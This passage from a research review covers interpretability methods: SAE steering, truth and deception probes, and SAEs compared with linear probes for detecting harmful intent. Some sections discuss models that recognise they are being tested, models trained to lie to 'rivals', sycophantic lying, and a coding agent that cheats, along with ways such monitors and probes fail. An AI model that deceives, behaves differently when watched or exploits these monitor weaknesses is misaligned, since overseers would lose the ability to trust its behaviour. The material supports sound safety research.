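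They also held features at a fixed value, whereas AxBench's main results came from adding a multiple of the feature's direction. This difference doesn't explain the improvement either, because Wu and colleagues had tried both methods, and holding the value fixed scored lower on average (0.088 against 0.165).

The choice of features has the best support. In one comparison, Jørgensen and Hansen kept Neuronpedia's labels but replaced random features with ones their method selected. The selected features steered better even without the output score, which added only a modest improvement. It is less clear how to choose good features. SAE-A, which picks the feature that best detects a concept, raised AxBench's average detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranked features in several ways and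 found that steering with more of the top-ranked ones did not consistently help.

The output score did badly in the best-controlled comparison so far. *From Input to Output* (2026) applied different filters to the same AxBench answers and scores, so only the choice of features varied. The study used layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model and averaged the results over stricter and looser versions of each filter. A new filter, which has a language model read descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature causes, beat the unfiltered features by 23.2% and the output score by 30.5%, so the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The smaller model may explain some of the disagreement with Arad and colleagues. The averaging may too, because their best results came from a strict threshold.

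The labels' contribution is harder to measure, because a new label changes the test as well as the method. Jørgensen and Hansen's main result also combines new labels with new features and easier topics. Labels and strength may not be fully separable either, because a label can be right at one strength and wrong at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a small Qwen model with a feature labelled roughly "disclaimers about being an AI". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. Strong amplification removed them, and at medium strength the model sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. In a small Gemma model, suppressing a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with talk of a collective "we".

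The judge makes mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a "cavalry" feature, the model rewrote "The chicken is ready to eat" with a horse in place of the chicken, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. It also gave 0 to code with a Spanish comment and greeting when the target was "spain". In a small trial, Danish undergraduates tended to give some higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did, but the researchers found no clear evidence of bias. Arad and colleagues changed the judge, the instructions and the averaging together, so their results don't show how much the judge mattered.

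### Do interpretable features steer better?

People who steer with SAEs often assume that a feature with a clear meaning will also be good for steering. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*). They measured interpretability with automatic descriptions, much as in the comparisons of neurons with SAEs, and measured steering with AxBench's procedure.

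They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where $\tau$ was 0.54. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore had reason to expect sparse SAEs to do better, but sparsity made little difference in their experiment.

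Wang and colleagues also propose their own way to select features. They amplify a feature and measure how much the model's confidence changes, in either direction, where $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities of its $k$ most likely next tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j.$$

They keep the features that change $C_k$ most. On the smaller Gemma 2 model, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for Arad and colleagues' output score. The abstract reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the paper's table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models. They also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best subset, which probably inflates the scores.

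The abstract adds that the correlation between interpretability and steering "vanishes" after this selection. But the paper correlates interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection ($\tau$ = −0.07, indistinguishable from zero), not with how well the SAE steers afterward. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable one's from 0.2 to 0.4, both gain 100%, and the more interpretable one still steers better. The experiments therefore support a weak link between interpretability and steering, but they don't show that the link disappears among the best features.

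### Steering on other models

Nearly all of these results come from Gemma 2, and a method that works there may fail on other models. Da Silva and colleagues studied this problem for three other steering methods, on up to 36 models from 14 families. None of the three uses SAEs, so the results are not direct evidence about SAE steering, but they show how much a steering method's success can depend on the model.

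DoLa is meant to make a model more factual by comparing the model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer. The original paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed an improvement there, from 26% to 32% on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. Of the nine other models they tried, only Pythia improved on this measure. Five stayed the same and three got worse, including the largest Qwen 2 model, which fell from 44% to 39%.

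How well function vectors work depends heavily on their settings. To make one, researchers give the model prompts with ten examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most (a head is one of the parallel parts of an attention block). They then add the result to the activations on a prompt without examples and check whether the model still does the task. With the usual settings, only 20% of model-task combinations reached at least 90% of the accuracy the model gets with five examples in its prompt. When Da Silva and colleagues also searched over the number of heads and the strength of the added vector, 52% did. In one Mistral model, the capitals task needed at least 128 heads, while the usual settings for a model of that size allow at most 16.

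Someone who had tried function vectors on that Mistral model with the usual settings would have wrongly concluded that they don't work. But 48% of the combinations still fell short after the search, and the true share is probably a little higher, because the researchers picked the best settings on the same 50 words they used for scoring. A failure with default settings is therefore weak evidence that a method can't work on a model, and there is also little reason to expect a method to work on the next model because it worked on one.

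### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

AxBench tests whether steering can add a topic to an otherwise good answer. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports the model's safety evaluations, describes using steering to check whether the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model's representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. They were also active when the model read emails that researchers had written to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model said much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that the researchers steered with both sparse autoencoder features and directions from contrasting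 pairs of sentences, which presented a scenario as either fictional or real.

This is an important use for a method that many readers had dismissed, and it doesn't contradict AxBench. An auditor can accept slightly clumsy text as long as the model's choices remain meaningful. Prompting, which performed best on AxBench, is also a less obvious alternative here, because telling a model it isn't being tested might make it more suspicious.

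The main worry is that steering might cause bad behaviour by damaging the model, instead of revealing what the model would do outside a test. A natural control is to steer just as hard in random directions, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that this can also damage the model's output. When they suppressed three features at once in the Qwen model, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholder text instead of content. Random directions that distorted the activations equally produced placeholder text in only 6 of 2,400 answers, but they made the model's vocabulary about a third less varied. Common automatic checks for repetitive or very short text can miss this damage. In some cases they reported no breakdown when the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

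Steering helped researchers study models' awareness of being tested, which remains a problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Vary the setting most likely to be wrong

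Before accepting that a method fails, a team can repeat the original test, changing only the setting that was most likely wrong. The original paper is a good place to look for that setting, since researchers often name the weakest part of their own experiment, as Wu and colleagues did when they blamed the labels.

The team should first rerun the original set-up without changes. Arad and colleagues did this, and without that rerun no one could tell that most of their gain at layer 31 did not come from their filter. As with neurons, the team should also apply the change to the competing methods if it could help them, as the new labels helped prompting.

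Trying only one change also reduces the risk of mistaking luck for success. If a team tries 20 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A team can still try many settings if it scores the best one on new examples.

The check can be much smaller than a benchmark. Computing output scores for 500 features takes about 50 minutes on one GPU, and Arad and colleagues paid 65 dollars for the judge's ratings on AxBench. For some projects, the task is the setting most likely to be wrong. Suppose a team wants to suppress a coding agent's awareness of being tested, and has ruled out SAE steering because of AxBench. It could take 40 transcripts in which the agent says it might be in a test, and rerun them with one relevant feature suppressed. It would also need to rerun them without steering, because the agent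 may not repeat the remark every time, and with steering along random directions at the same strength.

Suppose the agent makes the remark in 34 of the 40 reruns without steering, in 31 with random directions and in 12 with the feature suppressed. That would be good evidence that the feature affects the remark, whatever the method scored on AxBench. If suppressing the feature reduces the remark no more than the random directions do, the team has learned that steering with this feature fails on this agent at this strength. Its notes should state the result that narrowly, because "SAE steering doesn't work" would be another general claim that the team hasn't tested.

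## Checking that a measurement means what its name says: truth probes

The belief that truth probes track truth is a positive one, unlike the beliefs about neurons and steering. A truth probe is meant to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, or whether the model represents it as true. Such probes often score above 0.95 on data like their training data, so they clearly detect something, but it is difficult to show that they detect truth.

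### Finding knowledge without labels

A truth probe would be most useful for questions that people can't answer themselves, but nobody can label training data for those. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It has three steps:

1. Write each yes/no question twice, once ending in "Yes" ($x_i^+$) and once ending in "No" ($x_i^-$). One of the two texts is true and the other false.
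2. Record the model's activations on both texts. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the last word alone no longer separates them.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation vector into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

Training minimises this loss over $n$ questions:

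$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The first term rewards consistency. If "Are cats mammals? Yes" gets 0.9, then "Are cats mammals? No" should get 0.1. A probe could satisfy this term by giving every text 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by being small only when at least one of the two numbers is near 0. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of $0 + 0.01$, while 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of $0 + 0.25$. The confidence term alone would not be enough either, because a probe could satisfy it by giving every text 0.

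To answer a question, the probe averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$, and a result above 0.5 means "Yes". The loss is the same if true and false are swapped, so Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two assignments gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also seemed to work when a model's answers got worse. When the prompt began with wrong answers to other questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. According to a footnote, a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect on the models. This weakens the result, because the unusual prompt, rather than the false content, may have caused the drop.

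Burns and colleagues argued that CCS finds truth because "few other features" inside a language model would have this kind of consistency. Their own paper already contained a reason to doubt this belief. A simpler method, which ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most, was right 70.1% of the time.

### Any yes/no property reaches the same loss

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. Take any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as "the question mentions an animal". Now define a probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$. The two terms of its loss are

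$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

The second is zero because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. No probe can have a loss below zero, so this one is optimal, and its answer to every question is $h$.

Two questions are enough to see what this means:

| | "Are cats mammals?" | "Is 7 a prime number?" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes |
| Truth probe, $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
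| Animal probe, $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Loss of either probe | 0 | 0 |

For the second question, the animal probe's consistency term is $[0 - (1-1)]^2 = 0$ and its confidence term is $\min\{0, 1\}^2 = 0$. The probe answers "No", which is wrong. Swapping true and false would correct this answer but make the one about cats wrong. The loss therefore does not favor the truth probe over the animal probe.

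Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for them: any probe can be turned into one that answers according to any chosen property and has the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the property, they replace both of its outputs $p$ with $1-p$. The proof uses a slightly corrected confidence term, because the original term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1.

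The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can represent them on a real model's activations, or that training would find them. For example, the animal probe has to combine whether the question mentions an animal with whether the text ends in "Yes". A linear probe can do that only if the activations already contain the combination. Experiments are needed to determine whether CCS learns the wrong property in practice.

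### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews, each followed by a claim that its sentiment was positive or negative. A truth probe should distinguish the true claims from the false ones. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%) for CCS and two other unsupervised methods. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, but many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word while others did not.

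Because real data rarely contain anything so crude, a second experiment inserted a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned version of the model T5, where it became clear only when Alice repeated the opinion several times.

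In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. The examples in the prompt showed only that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers for companies and the right answers for everything else. The other two methods stayed accurate here. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer.

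Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment may track only whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match, rather than Alice's opinion. Alice's opinion and the match between the words agree on every example, so the experiment can't show which one the probe tracks.

Newer unsupervised methods have a similar weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing about the task makes the sun prominent to a model judging poetry. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added distracting properties to a set of maths problems. A sycophancy cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while a punctuation cue usually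 lowered it by less than 5 and a change of tense by less than 2. The paper also tried a fix from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) on some of its tests, but the fix did not change the conclusions.

The belief about CCS was questioned early. Farquhar and colleagues cite a post from the same month as the original paper that expressed reservations, and another from March 2023 that describes several different probes with low loss and high accuracy. Burns and colleagues had themselves called their investigation of what CCS finds preliminary. There is no good evidence that the belief delayed other work.

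### How far labelled truth probes transfer

Labels let the researcher choose what the probe should predict, but the probe can still learn something else that matches the labels, like the exclamation marks in the film reviews. Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about how well truth probes transfer to new kinds of data.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple factual statements and found that the probes transfer well, at least in capable models. When tested on negated statements about six topics, the probes failed on all six with the smallest Llama 2 models and succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", to exam questions and to trivia. As a practical test, the researchers used a probe to filter the model's trivia answers. About 55%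 of all answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted. They also ran the random-network control, and the AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven question-answering tasks to train probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct. Probes trained on three factual tasks worked on each other's tasks, but those trained on biology and arithmetic mostly worked only on the tasks they were trained on. Training on six tasks did not produce a good probe for the seventh.

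Much of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, while Azizian and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the target task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 could pass the first test and fail the second. The labels also differ. A model may represent its own wrong answer as true, so a probe for correctness has to detect mistakes that the model doesn't represent as mistakes.

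Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile such results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They suggest that a model has many truth directions, some that work for nearly every kind of statement and others for only one. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes for each kind transferred well to the others but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie.

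One kind of lying that Ying and colleagues studied was sycophantic lying. The model answered a science question alone, then again for a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. That label is questionable, because a model might sensibly defer to someone with a doctorate in the subject.

For the other kind, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. This result is less bad than it sounds because the training labels count false statements as honest, so a probe that learned which statements were factually true would rank ordinary statements backwards.

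When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one. This shows that a common direction exists, even though probes trained on a single domain miss it. Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of the training mixture, so the two results don't contradict each other. Leaving it out is the more realistic test for a monitor, since developers can't train on a kind of lie they haven't thought of.

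Ying and colleagues also found that the usual way of comparing two probes is misleading. The ordinary cosine between their directions explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. It counts all 8,192 dimensions equally, although the activations vary along fewer than 100 of them. Weighting the comparison by how much the test activations vary gave

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

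where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98%. Two probes can therefore look almost perpendicular and still rank real examples in much the same order. The measure can't replace a transfer test, though, because computing it requires a probe already trained on the target domain.

A transfer score also needs the right baseline, which isn't always 0.5. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of statements alone, without a language model. One classifier learned from statements that one number is larger than another, then judged statements that one number is smaller. Its accuracy was 0.00, presumably because naming a big number first makes the first kind of statement true and the second kind false. Published truth probes on the same pair of datasets had accuracies of 0.07 for a 13-billion-parameter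 model and 0.55 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's score is close to what wording alone predicts. The larger model's probe did not simply follow the wording, but its accuracy is still too low for it to be useful as a truth detector.

### Balancing the labels

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (November 2026) tried to make probes transfer better by changing the labels. A probe trained to detect correct answers can rely on length instead if correct answers tend to be shorter. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each appeared equally often with either word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word could predict the label by itself.

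They trained nonlinear probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others:

| Model and test set | Ordinary labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HaluEval | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HaluEval | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.59 | 0.57 |

On the original trivia set, probes trained on ordinary labels scored better for two of the three models. Someone who had tested only on that set would have preferred the probes that transferred worse.

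Bhandari and colleagues say that their design removes shortcuts based on the answer alone, but a nonlinear probe can still combine a feature of the answer, such as its length, with the word "True" or "False". If short answers are usually correct, "short and True, or long and False" predicts the balanced label just as well as "short" predicted the original one. This combination has the same form as the animal probe that defeats CCS. The two sets of probes also read activations at different tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

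### Does a score below chance mean that the truth is gone?

Suppose a truth probe works on an honest model but scores far below 0.5 after the model learns to deceive. A researcher might conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probe ranks nearly every pair of examples backwards, and reversing it would give 0.994. The score therefore doesn't support the claim that no information about truth is left, which would put the AUROC near 0.5. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar reversal without any deception. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements without "not" were nearly perfect on that kind of statement but scored close to 0 on the negated versions. In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that worked on both kinds.

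*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains how training a model to deceive can produce such a reversal. In a simple game, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user supplies a new code for each trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that no letter always means the same thing.

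| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

A researcher who fits a truth probe only on honest behaviour uses only the ally trials, where the true bit always matches the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Training a "truth probe" on these trials is the same calculation as training a "prescribed-answer probe", so it gives the same probe.

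On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for one label is a pair that it ranks incorrectly for the other, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

A truth score of 0.006 is therefore also a prescribed-answer score of 0.994. We would expect a probe that had learned the prescribed answer to score this low on truth, so the score doesn't show whether the model still represents the truth.

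Jayabahu fitted a second probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label. The main test used a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the ally-only probe scored 0.006 on new rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The mixed probe scored 1.000, so the truth was still easy to read.

The reversal doesn't always happen. Reinforcement learning taught two other models to give every rival the same answer, and the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those models. When two properties always coincide in the training data, that data can't show which one a probe will follow on new data, so researchers have to test each probe.

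### Refitting can change the measurement

A second experiment shows that a low score can come from the probe, with no change to the model's weights. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Fitting a new ally-only probe for each wording produced scores on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, which could suggest that some wordings make the model hide the truth. But when Jayabahu applied the probe fitted on one standard wording, unchanged, to the other fourteen, scores ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

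For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, so the usual validation would not have revealed a problem with either.

A frozen probe is sometimes a worse choice than a refitted one. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit from a rule, for example by comparing the number of items in two queues. A mixed probe frozen from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while a refitted one reached 1.000. Comparisons between prompts or training checkpoints should report both frozen and refitted scores, because a gap between them shows that the choice of probe matters.

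Jayabahu cautions that the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only one and was trained on labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model they haven't caught lying. The records also don't include the mixed probe's scores on new ally trials, so it isn't certain that one probe works for both roles. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt.

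Results from the harder game partly address this last worry. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, while a stated bit was readable by layer 4. But the models in that version lied to rivals only some of the time, and three attempts to train a reliable liar failed. All the experiments used one-word answers. They show that a score below chance isn't sufficient evidence that information about truth has been lost, but they don't show that aliasing caused the low scores other researchers have reported for deceptive models.

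### What a probe can read and what a model uses

Even if a probe detects truth, the model may not use that information to choose its answer. Jayabahu tried to make the lying Gemma model honest by adding the mixed probe's direction to its activations, but at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Ying and colleagues also found that steering had little effect. Directions specific to one domain slightly improved a model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

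Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied the question in more detail in *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026). They used a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to give wrong answers to factual statements. They used an SAE to describe the probe in terms of 16,384 features, then ranked the features once by how closely their directions matched the probe's and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

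They then removed groups of 16 features and counted how many of the model's answers changed:

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| Features closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
| Random features | 0.7% |

Removing the probe's direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers (first row), so the model does use what the probe reads, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. The narrower finding is that a feature's similarity to the probe is a poor guide to whether the model relies on that feature. Similarity doesn't reflect how active a feature is. When the researchers also took activity into account, 16 features were enough to change 17.6% of the answers.

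The changes also did not make the model more honest. In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so more answers could change in that direction, but a "True" answer was still almost three times as likely to change as a "False" one. These features seem to make the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that is correct. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

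A truth probe used as a monitor only has to read the activations, so it can work even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. But a team that wants to make a model more honest by changing its activations needs an intervention experiment, because a high AUROC doesn't show that the change will have any effect.

### Look for rival labels

In most of these cases, some other property (a rival label) matched truth in the data, so the experiment couldn't show which of the two the probe had learned. Researchers can check this by finding likely rivals and building examples where they differ from the intended label.

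The first step is to list other properties that could have produced the same labels. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) names coherence and likelihood as properties that its own truth probes might be detecting instead of truth. Other candidates include the answer the instructions ask for, the opinion of the user or a character, and the length and wording of the text. Bao and colleagues add what most people believe, which can be distinguished from the truth by using common misconceptions. For a linear probe meant to detect harmful intent, alarming vocabulary is an obvious alternative.

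The next step is to measure how often each rival agrees with the label in the training data. Many deception probes learn from a model that has received either an honest or a deceptive instruction. The intended label is "the model lied", and the rival is "the instruction was deceptive". With equal numbers of each instruction, Jayabahu shows that the two agree at a rate of

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big],$$

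where $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the shares of answers that are lies under each instruction. The formula covers only questions on which the deceptive instruction asks for a lie. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so $\gamma$ was about 0.785. Getting $m$ examples where the labels disagree takes about $m/(1-\gamma)$ examples in total. For 25 disagreements, that is about 116 at this rate, 500 at a rate of 0.95 and 2,500 at 0.99. If the model always obeys, $\gamma$ is 1 and no amount of data will help, so the team has to build the disagreements on purpose.

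The team then tests the existing probe on those examples before retraining anything. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) did this for a published type of truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B, with three test sets in which truth tended to disagree with a rival:

| Rival that disagrees with truth | The probe's AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|
| How likely the text is | 0.982 |
| What the model's assigned character believes | 0.621 |
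| Whether the answer follows instructions | 0.070 |

Separate tests are worth the effort because an average over the three would hide what went wrong. Here the probe failed on following instructions, ranking those examples almost entirely backwards. Likelihood, a common worry about truth probes, was not the problem.

The same paper suggests adding the missing disagreements to the training data. Its new examples tell the model to always give the wrong answer to a yes/no question. The false answer is then both likely and obedient, so a probe that tracks likelihood or obedience instead of truth gets these examples wrong. The final test should use a different kind of disagreement from those added in training, since a probe can also learn the particular form of the new examples.

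A team can rule out only the rival explanations it has thought of. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, any of which might match the truth on a given dataset. The check also requires questions whose answers the team knows, so it can't directly test a probe on the questions CCS was meant for, whose answers the team doesn't know.

A team building a monitor for a coding agent could run the check on its probe for cheating. Suppose the agent in the probe's training transcripts cheated whenever the prompt told it to and never otherwise, so the labels "cheated" and "told to cheat" match on every example. The team could collect 25 transcripts in which the agent was told to cheat but worked honestly, and 25 in which it cheated without being told to, perhaps because the task was impossible. On these 50 transcripts, the two labels are opposites.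 If the probe's AUROC is 0.22 for "cheated", it is 0.78 for "told to cheat", and the probe mostly detects prompts that ask for cheating. In real use, an agent that cheats will rarely have been told to, so the monitor would miss the cases it was built to catch.

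## Checking that a promising method is useful: sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The doubt about truth probes is whether a good score shows that the probe detects truth. SAE scores measured roughly what researchers intended, but nobody knew whether a better score made an SAE more useful.

Much of this work was based on the belief that SAEs would help with practical jobs, such as detecting dangerous requests or finding out why a model misbehaves, because people can read their units. But researchers mostly measured progress by how low the reconstruction error was at a given sparsity. If two SAEs each had 100 units active on an average token, they considered the one that reproduced the model's activations more closely to be better. Looking back in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it had no good way to interpret this number. It didn't know what error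 would be low enough, or what a lower error implied about what an SAE could do.

### Good reconstructions of the wrong features

Researchers often report reconstruction as explained variance,

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average activation.

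A high value is supposed to indicate that the SAE has found the model's real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations whose real features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of units and the correct number of active units.

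When all 3,200 artificial features were equally common, one kind of SAE found 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of these had a close match for only 3. In real models, some features are much more common than others. When the artificial features also varied in this way, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The best then found 43% of the features and the rest found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

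The percentages may not carry over to language models, because random directions overlap about five times as much in 100 dimensions as in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. But they still show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team published a test of whether SAEs are useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious jobs, such as noticing that a model only pretends to be aligned, they should already make something possible that simpler methods don't. The team wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to other people and might give SAEs an advantage, so it chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests missing from the training data.

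Probes built on SAE units were expected to work better on new data because they are sparse. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation vector, so it can pick up many small accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE units can pick up fewer of them. If one of those units meant "wants to hurt someone", the probe should keep working on new data.

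The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20. It had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from different datasets. It altered many of the prompts, some to try to make the model comply with a harmful request. Other alterations kept the alarming text but made the request innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution set used alterations of both kinds that the probes had not been trained on. The team labelled a harmful request as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

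| Probe | Familiar kinds of data | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower | About 0.05 lower |
| About 20 SAE units | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Best single SAE unit | Could not fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe |

The few-unit probes did well on familiar data but worse on new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Probes on the reconstruction showed that the SAE had discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts, which explains part of the result.

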